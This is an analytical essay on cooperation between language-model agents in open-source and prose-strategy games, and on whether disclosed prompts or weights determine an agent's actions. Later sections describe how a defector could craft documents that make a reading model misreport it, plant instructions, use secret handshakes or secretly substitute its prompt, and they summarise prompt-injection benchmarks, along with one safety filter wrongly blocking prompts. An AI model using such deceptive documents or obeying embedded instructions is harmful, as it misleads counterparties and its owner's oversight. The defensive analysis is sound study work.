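| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation: a third party acts for players who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The result for repetition is the most relevant to the repeated games of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. In *CoopEval*, a match continued after each round with probability 0.8, so players did not know when it would end. The payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma were T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If both players respond to any defection by defecting forever, continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. Defecting now is worth 7 points, 3 in this round and an expected 4 afterwards, so reciprocity alone can support cooperation in equilibrium.

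The two studies use different models, games and match lengths, so their results are not directly comparable. Selection in *CoopEval* is also limited to six models, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider only three instructions. But *CoopEval* shows that language models can reach almost full cooperation in repeated games without seeing any code.

Mediation is the closest of these arrangements to an open-source game. Players do not see each other's strategies, but the mediator's plan is public. A mediator could, for example, cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each earns 2. A player who backs out faces a defector and earns at most 1. This works like the copy-check program, with delegation taking the place of an identical text. The mediator only checks who has delegated, so nobody has to interpret an unfamiliar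 program.

The players must first agree on a mediator. In *CoopEval*, each model proposed one and the players voted. Most models did well, with average payoffs between 0.58 and 0.87, but GPT-4o averaged only 0.24. Tewolde and colleagues found that in some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best choice but still picked its action at random to "stay unpredictable". With a mediator like the one above, randomising can only lower its payoff, because the mediator cooperates only when both players delegate.

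## Natural-language documents as strategies: the Open-Strategy Dictator Game

The programs that Kimi K2 wrote could not call a language model. A program that could might send the opponent's source code to the model, get back a summary of the opponent's strategy, and act on the summary. Glass calls the program layer in this design vestigial because the program only acts on the summary, so players might as well submit descriptions of their strategies. He adds that descriptions are closer to practice, since organisations usually learn how others make decisions from observation and analysis rather than from source code.

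This argument is more persuasive about analysing a strategy than about carrying one out. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list formal verifiability as an advantage of programs, and a prose description lacks it. A program that calls a model can also fix the prompt, consult three models instead of one, and combine their answers by a rule that the opponent's text cannot change. A document leaves all of this to the model that interprets it.

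### The game

In an ordinary dictator game, one player (the dictator) divides a sum of money and the recipient must accept the result. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player submits a short document describing how it would decide as dictator. The dictator can share, which gives each player half of the endowment E, or take, which leaves the recipient with nothing.

A language model, which Glass calls the oracle, makes the decision. Its prompt contains the rules, both documents, and an instruction to follow only the dictator's document. The prompt includes the recipient's document because the dictator's rule may depend on it.

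A player who receives an amount v gets a utility of ln(1 + v), so each further unit is worth less than the last. With E = 60, half the endowment is worth ln 31, or 3.43, and all of it is worth ln 61, or 4.11. Sharing therefore costs the dictator 0.68 and gives the recipient 3.43. The ratio of the two is the exchange rate:

ρ = ln(1 + E/2) / [ln(1 + E) − ln(1 + E/2)] ≈ 5.07.

A player can afford to share with five others if doing so persuades one more player to share with it.

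In a single round, the dictator gains nothing by sharing. The incentive to share comes from the tournament, in which every document plays every other document in both roles. These payoffs are totals over the two rounds between a pair of players, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other shares | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.54 |
| **Take** | 7.54, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

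This is a mild Prisoner's Dilemma. Hutter's payoffs have the same structure, with an exchange rate of 3. In Todorov and colleagues' model, learners near the midpoint would start to cooperate more at a coupling of 1/ρ, or about 0.20, compared with 0.43 for the default payoffs.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only for players who may end up in either role. A player certain to always be the dictator would do best by taking everything. This is a problem for Glass's motivating example, a first meeting between two civilisations of very unequal power, because the stronger one has a reason to share only if it might later meet someone even stronger.

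### Nine documents

The main tournament has nine documents, about 500 words in total. Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions, including those in which a document meets a copy of itself. The table lists how many shares each document gave and received.

| Document | Shares with | Given | Received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who do not share with selfish players | 3 | 7 | 59.005 |
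| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.651 |
| Conditional cooperator | Other conditional cooperators, with the benefit of the doubt | 7 | 7 | 56.298 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems kind or cooperative, and not only towards copies | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose decisions depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.864 |
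| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.076 |
| Selfish | No one | 0 | 1 | 40.432 |

A player that takes in each of its nine rounds as dictator and never receives a share scores 36.998. Each share given lowers the score by 0.677, and each share received raises it by 3.434. Selfish never shares and receives only from Generous, so it comes last. Mirror shares with everyone except Selfish.

Generous comes second to last because four of the other documents take from it. *Round 26*, a transcript on the project's website, shows one of these decisions with a slightly different version of Generous. The dictator is Intelligence, whose document defines an intelligent player as one whose strategy would be hard to write as a Python script without AI. The model wrote Generous's strategy as a two-line Python function that always returns "SHARE", concluded that Generous was not intelligent, and took everything.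 The model applied both documents correctly, since a sincere cooperator can fail Intelligence's test.

### The dispute over Generous

Players also have a strategic reason to take from someone who always shares. In a population of conditional cooperators with no defectors, Generous earns as much as everyone else, so nothing stops it from becoming common. Each additional Generous player would then give a future defector another 3.43.

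Glass describes two responses to this problem, which he calls second-order norms because they depend on how a player treats third parties. Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who shares with the selfish, including Generous. Chivalry instead protects Generous by treating each recipient as that recipient would treat a player who always shares. A player gains 0.68 by taking from a Generous player, but loses 3.43 for every Chivalry player who refuses to share in response. Exploiting Generous players therefore yields a net gain only if they outnumber Chivalry players by more than five to one.

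The next table shows how the two norms collide. Each row is a dictator and each column a recipient.

| | Mirror | Coalition | Chivalry | Generous | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share | Share | Share | Share | Take |
| **Coalition** | Share | Share | Take | Take | Take |
| **Chivalry** | Share | Take | Share | Share | Take |
| **Generous** | Share | Share | Share | Share | Share |
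| **Selfish** | Take | Take | Take | Take | Take |

The coalition takes from Generous, so Chivalry takes from the coalition. Chivalry shares with Generous, which counts as subsidising the selfish under the coalition's document, so the coalition takes from Chivalry. Each earns 4.11 from their meeting instead of 6.87, although both are meant to reward cooperation. Two copy-check programs can likewise defect against each other because of a stray comment. A language model can ignore a difference in wording, but these two documents differ in what they require.

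Glass's formal definitions have a related problem. He defines an exploiter as a strategy that takes from one that shares with it, and a subsidiser as one that shares with an exploiter. The coalition takes from Generous, so it is itself an exploiter. Everyone who shares with it is then a subsidiser, and it would have to take from all of them, even copies of itself. His proof that the coalition makes Generous earn less than conditional cooperators requires a narrower definition, under which taking from a subsidiser does not count as exploitation.

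He has a precedent for this in Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), who searched systematically through simple reputation rules and found eight that kept cooperation stable. In all eight, a player who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation keeps a good one. But those rules work when the whole population uses the same one, whereas each document in this game sets its own criteria for who deserves punishment.

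### Which documents spread

One strategy weakly dominates another if it never earns less against any opponent in the pool and earns more against at least one. Six of the nine documents are weakly dominated, which leaves Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry. A population that is entirely Selfish is still a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can earn more than 4.11 against Selfish. Glass rules out this equilibrium by assuming that authors are never certain what others will submit. An author who thinks every document in the pool has some chance of appearing expects to earn less from a weakly dominated document than from a document that dominates it.

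To find out which documents would become common, he assumes that document i has the share

f_i = e^(β·R_i) / Σ_k e^(β·R_k),

where R_i is its average payoff against the same population. The number β determines how strongly higher payoffs are rewarded. Starting from some initial shares, he computes the payoffs, uses them to calculate new shares, and repeats this until the shares stop changing.

At β = 1, selection is weak, and Mirror has 19.8% of the population and Selfish 1.6%. At β = 20, a population that starts with equal shares ends up split equally among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperator is weakly dominated by the coalition, but it survives because the documents that would have treated it differently from the coalition have almost disappeared.

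Other starting points at β = 20 lead to a population in which Generous survives, with 30% Mirror, about 19% Chivalry, and about 17% each of Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous. Of 2,000 random starting points, 79.6% led to the coalition's outcome and 20.4% to Chivalry's. Chivalry prevails roughly when its initial share exceeds 10% plus 1.3 times the coalition's.

The coalition has the advantage because it can take from four documents that share with it, while Chivalry can take from only two. When all the documents are equally common, the coalition's average payoff is 0.15 higher, which with β = 20 makes it about 20 times as common as Chivalry after one step. A more gradual process might change which starting points lead to which outcome. Nearly every round ends in sharing either way, and total welfare differs by only 0.3%, so the outcome matters mainly for Generous.

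Glass also finds that Chivalry's outcome is no longer stable if about 11% of authors care only about total welfare and the rest only about their own payoff. If all the welfare-minded authors adopt the same document, Generous is the second-worst choice, ahead of only Selfish, because self-interested authors respond with documents that exploit it.

He tabulates results only for the pool of nine, but reports that adding another document can create or remove dominance and shift the boundary between the two outcomes. No document can be dominant against every possible opponent, because someone can always write another that recognises it and takes only from it.

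### Judgement in place of proof

In this game, a language model's judgement replaces FairBot's proof, and the model can be wrong. A cooperative player loses 3.43 each time it is misread, but only 0.68 when it mistakenly shares with a defector. Authors therefore have a strong incentive to make cooperative intentions clear.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated all 81 decisions. Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, Fable agreed with Opus 4.6 on 78, and Sol and Fable agreed with each other on 76. Eight of Fable's decisions came from Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety filter wrongly flagged prompts containing Chivalry as a cybersecurity risk. Generous and Selfish account for 18 decisions that need no interpretation, which makes the agreement slightly less impressive. The models disagreed on five of the other 63, or 8%.

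All five disagreements are about second-order questions, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous for the coalition, and they are enough to change the winner. If Chivalry had shared with Conditional cooperator, Conditional cooperator would have scored 59.732 and come first instead of fourth. If the coalition had shared with Anti-exploiter, Anti-exploiter would have tied with Mirror for first place.

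The model did reach that decision in *Round 8*, which comes from an earlier version of the game with a slightly different coalition document. It reasoned that Anti-exploiter is not overly generous because it places some conditions on sharing. The top of the ranking also depends on the endowment. With the same decisions but an endowment of 56 instead of 60, the coalition would have beaten Mirror. At the bottom, Generous and Selfish finish eighth and ninth however the five disputed decisions turn out.

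### When two Mirrors meet

Mirror is a prose version of the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do." When two Mirrors play each other, both sharing and both taking are consistent with the rule, so reasoning through it can't determine which they will do.

In *Round 12*, the model checked both answers, found both consistent, and chose SHARE as the "charitable and natural interpretation" of a document about reciprocity. Glass defends the choice by appealing to what the author probably meant. The best-known reciprocal strategy, tit for tat, opens by cooperating, and two Mirrors that took from each other would punish the players they were written to reward.

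This is a sensible way to read a sincere document, but nothing guarantees that a model will read it that way. Glass describes the choice as "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". Löb's theorem ensures that two FairBots cooperate, whereas two Mirrors share because current language models read charitably. All three models did so here, but one trained to be more suspicious could follow the same text and take instead of sharing.

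Much of Mirror's success depends on that charity. If two Mirrors took from each other, Universalizability would also take from Mirror, because it judges a player by how that player's copies treat each other. Mirror would take from Universalizability in return. Even if no other decision changed, Mirror's score would fall to 53.54, dropping it from first place to fifth.

The model does not always notice the circularity. In *Round 3*, an earlier wording of the coalition's document played against a copy of itself, and the model concluded that each copy would recognise the other as cooperative. It did not consider that both copies could instead refuse to share, and that each would then be right to call the other selfish, because the document defines anyone who won't share with it as selfish.

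Another risk is that the model's decisions may be incompatible, because it makes each one in a separate prompt. When Mirror meets Conditional cooperator, the model decides what Mirror does in one prompt and what Conditional cooperator does in another. In this tournament, Mirror's decisions were compatible with those of the other players, as it treated every player the way that player treated it.

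Some documents avoid the problem by including a base case, as εGroundedFairBot does with its small chance of cooperating outright. Chivalry's base case is a player who always shares. In *Round 54*, Chivalry plays against itself, adopts its own rule and applies it to a player who always shares. It therefore adopts "always share", and the process ends. When Mirror plays against Chivalry in *Round 14*, the question also has a definite answer, because Chivalry's decision depends on how Mirror would treat a player who always shares.

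Glass claims that Universalizability also resolves the circularity, but this is only partly true. Universalizability's rule requires working out whether copies of the recipient would share with each other. If the recipient is Mirror, this is the same unanswerable question as before. If the recipient is another Universalizability, what each copy does depends on what its own copies would do, and again both sharing and not sharing are consistent.

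Mirror's author could fix the document by adding a sentence: "When predicting the recipient, assume that it expects me to share." A second Mirror that expects to receive a share would share in return, so two copies would share with each other whatever the model's disposition, but Mirror would still take from Selfish.

### A strategist who wants to be misread

The nine documents are short, and none is written to appear more cooperative than it is. When Glass announced the game in November 2025, a commenter predicted that it would turn into a contest in writing adversarial prompts. Someone explained in a reply that the organisers review entries by hand and reject clear attempts to give the model instructions. Such attempts are also a problem for AI agents outside games.

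A defector could disguise itself without hiding any instructions, by promising to share with "every sincere cooperator" and then defining sincerity so narrowly that nobody qualifies. Anti-exploiter would be the easiest to fool, because part of its test is whether the recipient's strategy could be described as kind. Mirror and Chivalry require the model to predict a particular decision, so a friendly tone would not be enough to fool them, though a complicated definition might still make the model predict wrongly.

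The payoffs give some protection against this. A player who always takes earns 7.54 from a pair of rounds if the other player misreads its document and 4.11 if not, compared with 6.87 for mutual sharing. Deception is therefore worthwhile only if it works more than 80% of the time. With the default Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and otherwise perfect readers, the threshold would be 50%.

The accuracy the readers need also depends on the exchange rate. If they classify cooperators and defectors correctly with the same probability, conditional cooperators earn more than defectors when that probability is above ρ/(2ρ − 1).

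| Exchange rate ρ | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 5.07 (endowment of 60) | 55% |
| 3 (Hutter's payoffs) | 60% |
| 1.1 | 92% |

Glass tested other payoffs and found that cooperation prevails whenever half the endowment is worth more than half as much as all of it (ρ > 1). But he kept the 81 decisions fixed, so this result assumes that the model reads the documents no less accurately when the payoffs are less favourable. When sharing is barely worthwhile, even occasional misreadings would make defection the better choice.

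These thresholds are averages, but an author can search for a document that the model always misreads, just as owners can with networks and programs. If such a document replaced Selfish and always took while all eight other players shared with it, it would score 64.47, ahead of Mirror's 58.38.

Using one model for everything also makes prediction easier. The model that predicts Chivalry's decision on Mirror's behalf later makes that decision, so a misunderstanding of the document can affect both in the same way and go unnoticed. If each player relied on its own model, one model would have to predict another's decisions. The high agreement between Opus, Sol and Fable suggests that such predictions would usually be correct for short, sincere documents, but it provides no evidence about documents written to make two models disagree.

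An honest document can also exploit some rules. For example, a document that shares only with copies of itself passes Universalizability's test, because its copies share with each other, and it can then take from Universalizability. If this document replaced Selfish in the tournament and the other documents took from it, it would score about 46.6 and still come last. The coalition exploits others more successfully because four of the documents it takes from share with it anyway.

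The organisers also ban secret handshakes, in which documents recognise each other by a phrase that has no effect on how they treat anyone else. Without this rule, one author could enter one document meant to win and several helpers that share with it and take from its rivals. Each helper would lower Mirror's score by 2.76, more than fifty times its lead over the coalition. A reviewer can reject an obvious password, but an ordinary phrase could work just as well.

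Generous would become even weaker, since every disguised defector could take from it. Openly selfish documents would still do badly as long as most players refused to share with them. The tournament results don't guarantee that conditional cooperation would still win, because that depends on readers catching defectors who have studied how those readers interpret documents. The order of the leading documents is even less certain, since a single disputed decision can change it when every author is sincere.

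## Whether the disclosed weights or prompt determine what the agent does

Program games assume a referee that runs exactly what each player submitted. In Glass's tournament, a single language model filled this role by computing every decision from the submitted documents. Most AI agents run on their owners' computers, with no referee. An owner can show the other player a cooperative document, or a complete file of weights, and then run something else. Even if the owner runs exactly what it disclosed, the agent may not behave as the document describes.

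### Five inputs to one action

A language-model agent's action depends on at least five things:

a = F(W, p, c, t, r).

W is the model's weights, and p is the system prompt, the owner's standing instructions, which come before everything else the model reads. The rest of the context, c, includes earlier moves and the opponent's document. The tools and surrounding software, t, fetch information for the model and carry out its decisions. The software uses random numbers, r, to sample the model's output. A player who discloses only p leaves the other four unspecified.

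Agents given the same prompt can act very differently if their weights differ. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) gave the same prompts to several small models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In a game called Harmony, action A earns 5 or 3 points, depending on the partner's action, and action B earns 1 or 0, so A is better whatever the partner does. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself. Qwen changed its action from one round to the next 99.8% of the time, and Gemma 13.4% of the time. Someone who had seen only the prompt could not have predicted this difference.

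Disclosing the weights as well would remove this source of doubt, but the context, tools and sampling would remain sources of doubt. Private software around public weights can reverse the final decision, as in the earlier example of a disclosed parameter with a hidden coupling.

### An unenforced prompt is formally a message

Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that don't bind the players or directly affect their payoffs. Each player sends a message, reads the other's, and then chooses an action. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is still the better choice after any exchange of such messages, so both players defect in every equilibrium.

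In a program game, player 1 cannot change how its program acts without changing the text that player 2's program reads, and the deterrent against defection depends on this.

If player 1 publishes the prompt p₁ but privately runs p₁′, player 2's agent still reads p₁, so the choice of p₁′ affects only player 1's own action. If both players publish the copy-check rule as their prompt, player 1 can run "Always defect" and earn 5 instead of 3. The published prompt therefore works like a cheap-talk message, even if its wording is as precise as a program's. Player 1's switch is an example of the undetectable deviations that Duclaux and colleagues describe.

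As with a reader that looks for defecting networks, a check that catches more than half of substituted prompts before player 2 acts is enough to make substitution unprofitable.

### How closely models follow published specifications

Even when an owner is honest and substitutes nothing, the model may not follow the document it received. Researchers have measured this mainly with specifications that developers publish for their own models and train them to follow, and with policies that owners put in the system prompt.

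Specifications leave much more to interpretation than programs do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with good judgement that the model applies in context, and lists transparency as an advantage of clear rules. Judgement may handle unforeseen cases better, but a reader of the document then has to predict how the model will judge each case.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts that GPT-4.1 wrote to probe individual statements in three developers' documents. In the main test, a model from each developer rated whether its own answers complied with that developer's document. Anthropic's model rated 81.6% of its answers compliant, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The Google document was a 2022 list of rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, so Google's result is weak evidence of whether its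 later models do what Google currently promises.

Some of the failures came from the wording of OpenAI's specification, which tells models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked this as a violation. Careful readers could disagree about what the specification requires in this case.

OpenAI's own results are somewhat better. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to cover every section of the company's specification that concerns text. The prompts represent everyday use and don't try to trick the model. One instructs the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe describe the specification as a "north star". That is a fair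 description of a goal, but it gives another player little reason to trust that the model will comply.

In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) added adversarial prompts and looked separately at hard rules, which are worded with "must" or "shall". When each model was tested on its own developer's hard rules, Claude Haiku failed 0 of 88 tests, Claude Sonnet 3 of 87 and GPT-4o 58 of 160. They call this the first measurement of its kind, but Ahmed and colleagues published a similar one the year before.

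These failure rates depend heavily on which model judges the answers. On the same sample of answers, GPT-4o's failure rate was 35.0% with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, 22.5% with a Google model and 42.5% with an OpenAI model. The Claude models had far fewer failures under all three judges. But OpenAI's document was also harder to follow, and the Claude models broke about 19% of its hard rules. GPT-4o is also an old model, and on a matched set of tests its failure rate was 41.5%, compared with 31.7% for the newer GPT-5.5.

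These studies measure whether conduct matches a document. Fidelity also requires that the document determine the conduct, so that a different document would produce different conduct. GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on Anthropic's specification than on OpenAI's, and Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model unconnected to either document, also scored higher on Anthropic's. A model can evidently satisfy many rules that had no influence on it, because most developers train for similar behaviour.

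### What a policy in the prompt changes

Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*. They had GPT-4.1 write 300 policies for businesses in 30 industries, containing rules that a model would not follow by default, such as a ban on improving students' essays. They then sent requests that each broke one of 1,100 rules, with and without the policy in the system prompt. In a further test, an attacking model tried up to five strategies per rule, each in a conversation of up to seven turns.

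| Model | Clear violations without the policy | With the policy | Rules broken under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 0.2% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3% | 1.8% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0% | 1.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 84.4% |

The first two columns show that the policy changed behaviour. Nearly all the remaining violations occurred under attack. Without an attack, when several permitted requests came before the forbidden one, the violation rate stayed below 2% for every model except the smaller Llama, at 7.9%. The figures under attack are less certain, because the automated judge agreed only moderately with human annotators. They also count a rule as broken if any of the five attack strategies succeeded.

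An opponent has a reason to apply this kind of pressure. If an agent's document commits it to cooperate only with cooperators, a defector gains by persuading the agent to ignore that condition. In a one-shot game, the defector can attempt this only through its own document, but a repeated game or a negotiation offers many opportunities.

Asking an agent to repeat its rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes conversations in which models developed ideas under fixed constraints while the user pressed for more. In 42.1% of runs after one turn and 86.8% after five, Gemini Flash-Lite broke constraints that it could still state correctly. The rate for GPT-5.4 never exceeded 21.1%. *Prompt Governance?*, a review of research on system instructions, reports other sources of instability, including instruction order and conflicts between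 instructions.

Unreliability also benefits the unreliable player at its partner's expense. Suppose a player's document commits it to cooperate, but its model follows the document only 87% of the time, while the partner always cooperates. The player earns 5 − 2 × 0.87 = 3.26 on average, and the partner earns 2.61. The player gains from its model's lapses, so it has little incentive to fix them. After a single defection, the partner cannot tell whether the cause was an unreliable model or a substituted prompt.

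A record of past conduct would help, but outsiders see only part of it. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that it is often unclear which promised behaviours a developer has tested, or whether an incident is isolated. For example, the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex covers whether the model avoids destructive actions on data, but does not clearly include a test of whether it stops to ask for approval when it should.

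### Instructions in the opponent's document

A copy-check program only compares the characters in its opponent's text, whereas a language model receives that text in the same input as its owner's instructions. If the opponent's document also contains instructions, the model may follow them. Its action would then depend on a rule the owner never wrote, and the owner's document would no longer describe what the model does.

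Developers try to prevent this by training models to follow the system prompt over the user, and the user over text retrieved by a tool. In early 2025, *Control Illusion* reported that separating system messages from user messages did not reliably make models follow the system prompt over the user. When nothing conflicted with a single constraint, the models followed it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time.

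More recent models do better on average, but they vary widely. In *IH-Benchmark*, a study for the security company HiddenLayer, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in 2,323 situations with conflicting instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time and resisted instructions in retrieved text 69.6% of the time. On the second measure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%.

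Average resistance also depends on what the embedded instruction asks for. Models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information, but only 45.4% of instructions to misreport what the retrieved text said. A defector would need only the second kind of instruction, to make the model reading its document describe it as cooperative.

Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. A detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's resistance from 31.0% to 88.9% but barely changed Qwen's. An owner therefore can't assume that the same warning will protect every model.

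Newer models are not always safer either. According to *INFUSE* (2026), embedded instructions compromised 19.6% of runs across the models tested. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for both the much smaller GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Claude Haiku 4.5's success at the original tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. In a game, a reader that gives up on suspicious documents may defect against honest players.

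An opponent who can make many attempts is more dangerous than the success rate per attempt suggests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If attempts succeed independently, an opponent who can rehearse against a copy of the reader has an even chance of success within 139 attempts at the lowest rate and within 8 at the highest. Rehearsing against a different model can also work, since attacks that succeeded on the most robust models transferred to others in 44% to 81% of cases.

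An owner can limit the damage by giving the reading model no tools and letting it output only "cooperative" or "uncooperative". The opponent's document then cannot make the agent reveal secrets or spend money, but it can still cause the model to output the wrong label. A stricter policy is to defect against any opponent whose document addresses its reader. Honest authors could easily avoid writing such documents, but the reading model would still have to recognise them.

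### What cheap talk does to language-model agents

Lorè and colleagues studied how messages affect play, which is relevant here if unenforced prompts are only messages. They used four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Harmony and two other games, each with six different descriptions of the setting. For each combination of model, game and description, 100 pairs of agents played with messages and 100 without, making 19,200 pairs in all. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. With messages, both agents wrote one sentence before each round and saw the other's sentence before acting.

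The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all 96 combinations of model, game and setting, the rate fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Actions became significantly more stable in 71 combinations, became less stable in 5 and showed no clear change in 20. The table gives the rates for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Changes of action without messages | With messages |
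|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% | 13.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% | 21.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% | 35.5% |

Messages also made the agents more cooperative. The share of rounds in which both agents chose A (cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma) rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

This does not contradict the theory, since repetition can support cooperation without any binding promise. It also isn't evidence that the agents did what they announced, because an agent that announces cooperation and then defects ten times in a row counts as perfectly stable. The experiment never made the announced action binding, so it cannot show how much enforcement would add. A natural extension would carry out the announced action automatically in some matches and count how often agents do what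 they announced in the rest.

Much of the effect comes from unusual behavior in two models. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's agents and 83.2% of Granite's changed their action after every round. Messages largely ended this alternation, which accounts for average reductions of 83 points for Qwen and 74 for Granite. The reductions were 15 points for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

The content of the messages also did not always matter. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded matches with the partner's latest message replaced by unrelated text, and recalculated how likely the agent was to change its action. In Falcon, the unrelated text reduced that likelihood about as much as the real message did. In Qwen, the real message had a stronger effect, at 12.9 points compared with 7.4 for the unrelated text. So a document can influence an agent's behaviour without the agent treating it as a commitment.

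### Committing to a file

Cryptography and secure hardware can replace parts of the referee. The simplest method is a hash commitment.

1. Each player puts its weights, system prompt, list of tools and sampling settings into one file, and adds a long random number so that nobody can guess a short prompt by hashing likely candidates.
2. Both players publish the hashes of their files.
3. They then exchange the files, and each recomputes the other's hash.

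A matching hash proves that the player chose the file before seeing its opponent's, because finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. The method works for models of any size. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which one processor core can hash in a few minutes.

The hash does not show that the owner runs the disclosed file. Ahmed and colleagues cite audits that found companies may serve compressed versions of a model without disclosing it, and a player could replace its model entirely. But the other player can later rerun the decision from the disclosed file and compare the results. If this audit happens with probability φ and a player who fails it loses a deposit of D points, a player who substitutes another model gains 2 points but loses φD on average. With audits in one match out of ten, a deposit above 20 points removes the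 incentive to substitute.

Such an audit needs the same random numbers as the original run. If the owner can choose them, it can try different numbers until the model gives the answer it wants. A model that cooperates 95% of the time defects on average once in 20 tries. To prevent this, each player can commit to a random number in advance, and both can use the sum as the seed for sampling.

Even then, an honest rerun may give a different answer. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a Qwen model 1,000 times with random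 sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. They made all 1,000 agree by fixing the order of operations, which slowed the model. An auditor could instead tolerate small differences, but a dishonest owner could then cheat within that tolerance without being detected.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can show that a particular file was in use when the agent acted. Its processors have a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter through software.

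1. The protected area loads the program that runs the model and records its hash.
2. This program loads the weights and system prompt and records their hashes too.
3. The other player sends a fresh random number, so that an old report will not do.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
5. The other player checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The program signs its later outputs with a key that never leaves the protected area.

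This proves that the output came from the stated program and weights, provided the chip is genuine and intact. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the method slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and caused almost no slowdown for the largest model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters. The method doesn't limit the size of the model, but a model that needs several processors also needs protected connections between them.

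Attestation is weak because it requires trust in the manufacturer and in whoever has the machine. In 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory. Someone with such a key can sign a false report. In an open-source game, the machine's owner is often the player who wants to deceive, whereas a cloud customer may consider the attack unlikely because the data centre's operator has no motive for it. Players could avoid this problem by running both agents in a data centre that neither controls.

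### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with the committed weights produces a particular output from a particular input.

1. The player publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights.
2. It rewrites the network's calculation as a long list of equations in whole numbers. Lookup tables handle the operations that are not simple sums and products.
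3. It runs the model and constructs a short proof that the committed weights, the input and the output satisfy all of the equations.
4. The other player checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model, and never sees the weights.

The guarantee rests on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip or its location, but producing the proof takes a great deal of computing. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Without the proof, such a pass takes a modern graphics processor about a second or less. If the proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours. Better methods and hardware may have shortened these times since 2024, but for now the technique best suits a small network or a single decision that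 is worth the wait.

Whole-number arithmetic removes rounding differences, since every correct calculation gives exactly the same result. But the proof then applies to a rounded version of the model, and the owner has to act on that version's output instead of the original's.

### What the substitutes leave open

The table compares how the methods cope with four ways in which an agent's conduct can depart from the disclosed file.

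| Problem | Hash commitment | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner fine-tunes the model later | Visible only if someone reruns the decision | Visible if the program signs every output | Visible if every output comes with a proof |
| The agent uses undisclosed tools | Not visible | Visible only if the tools run inside the protected area | Not visible, because the proof takes the input as given |
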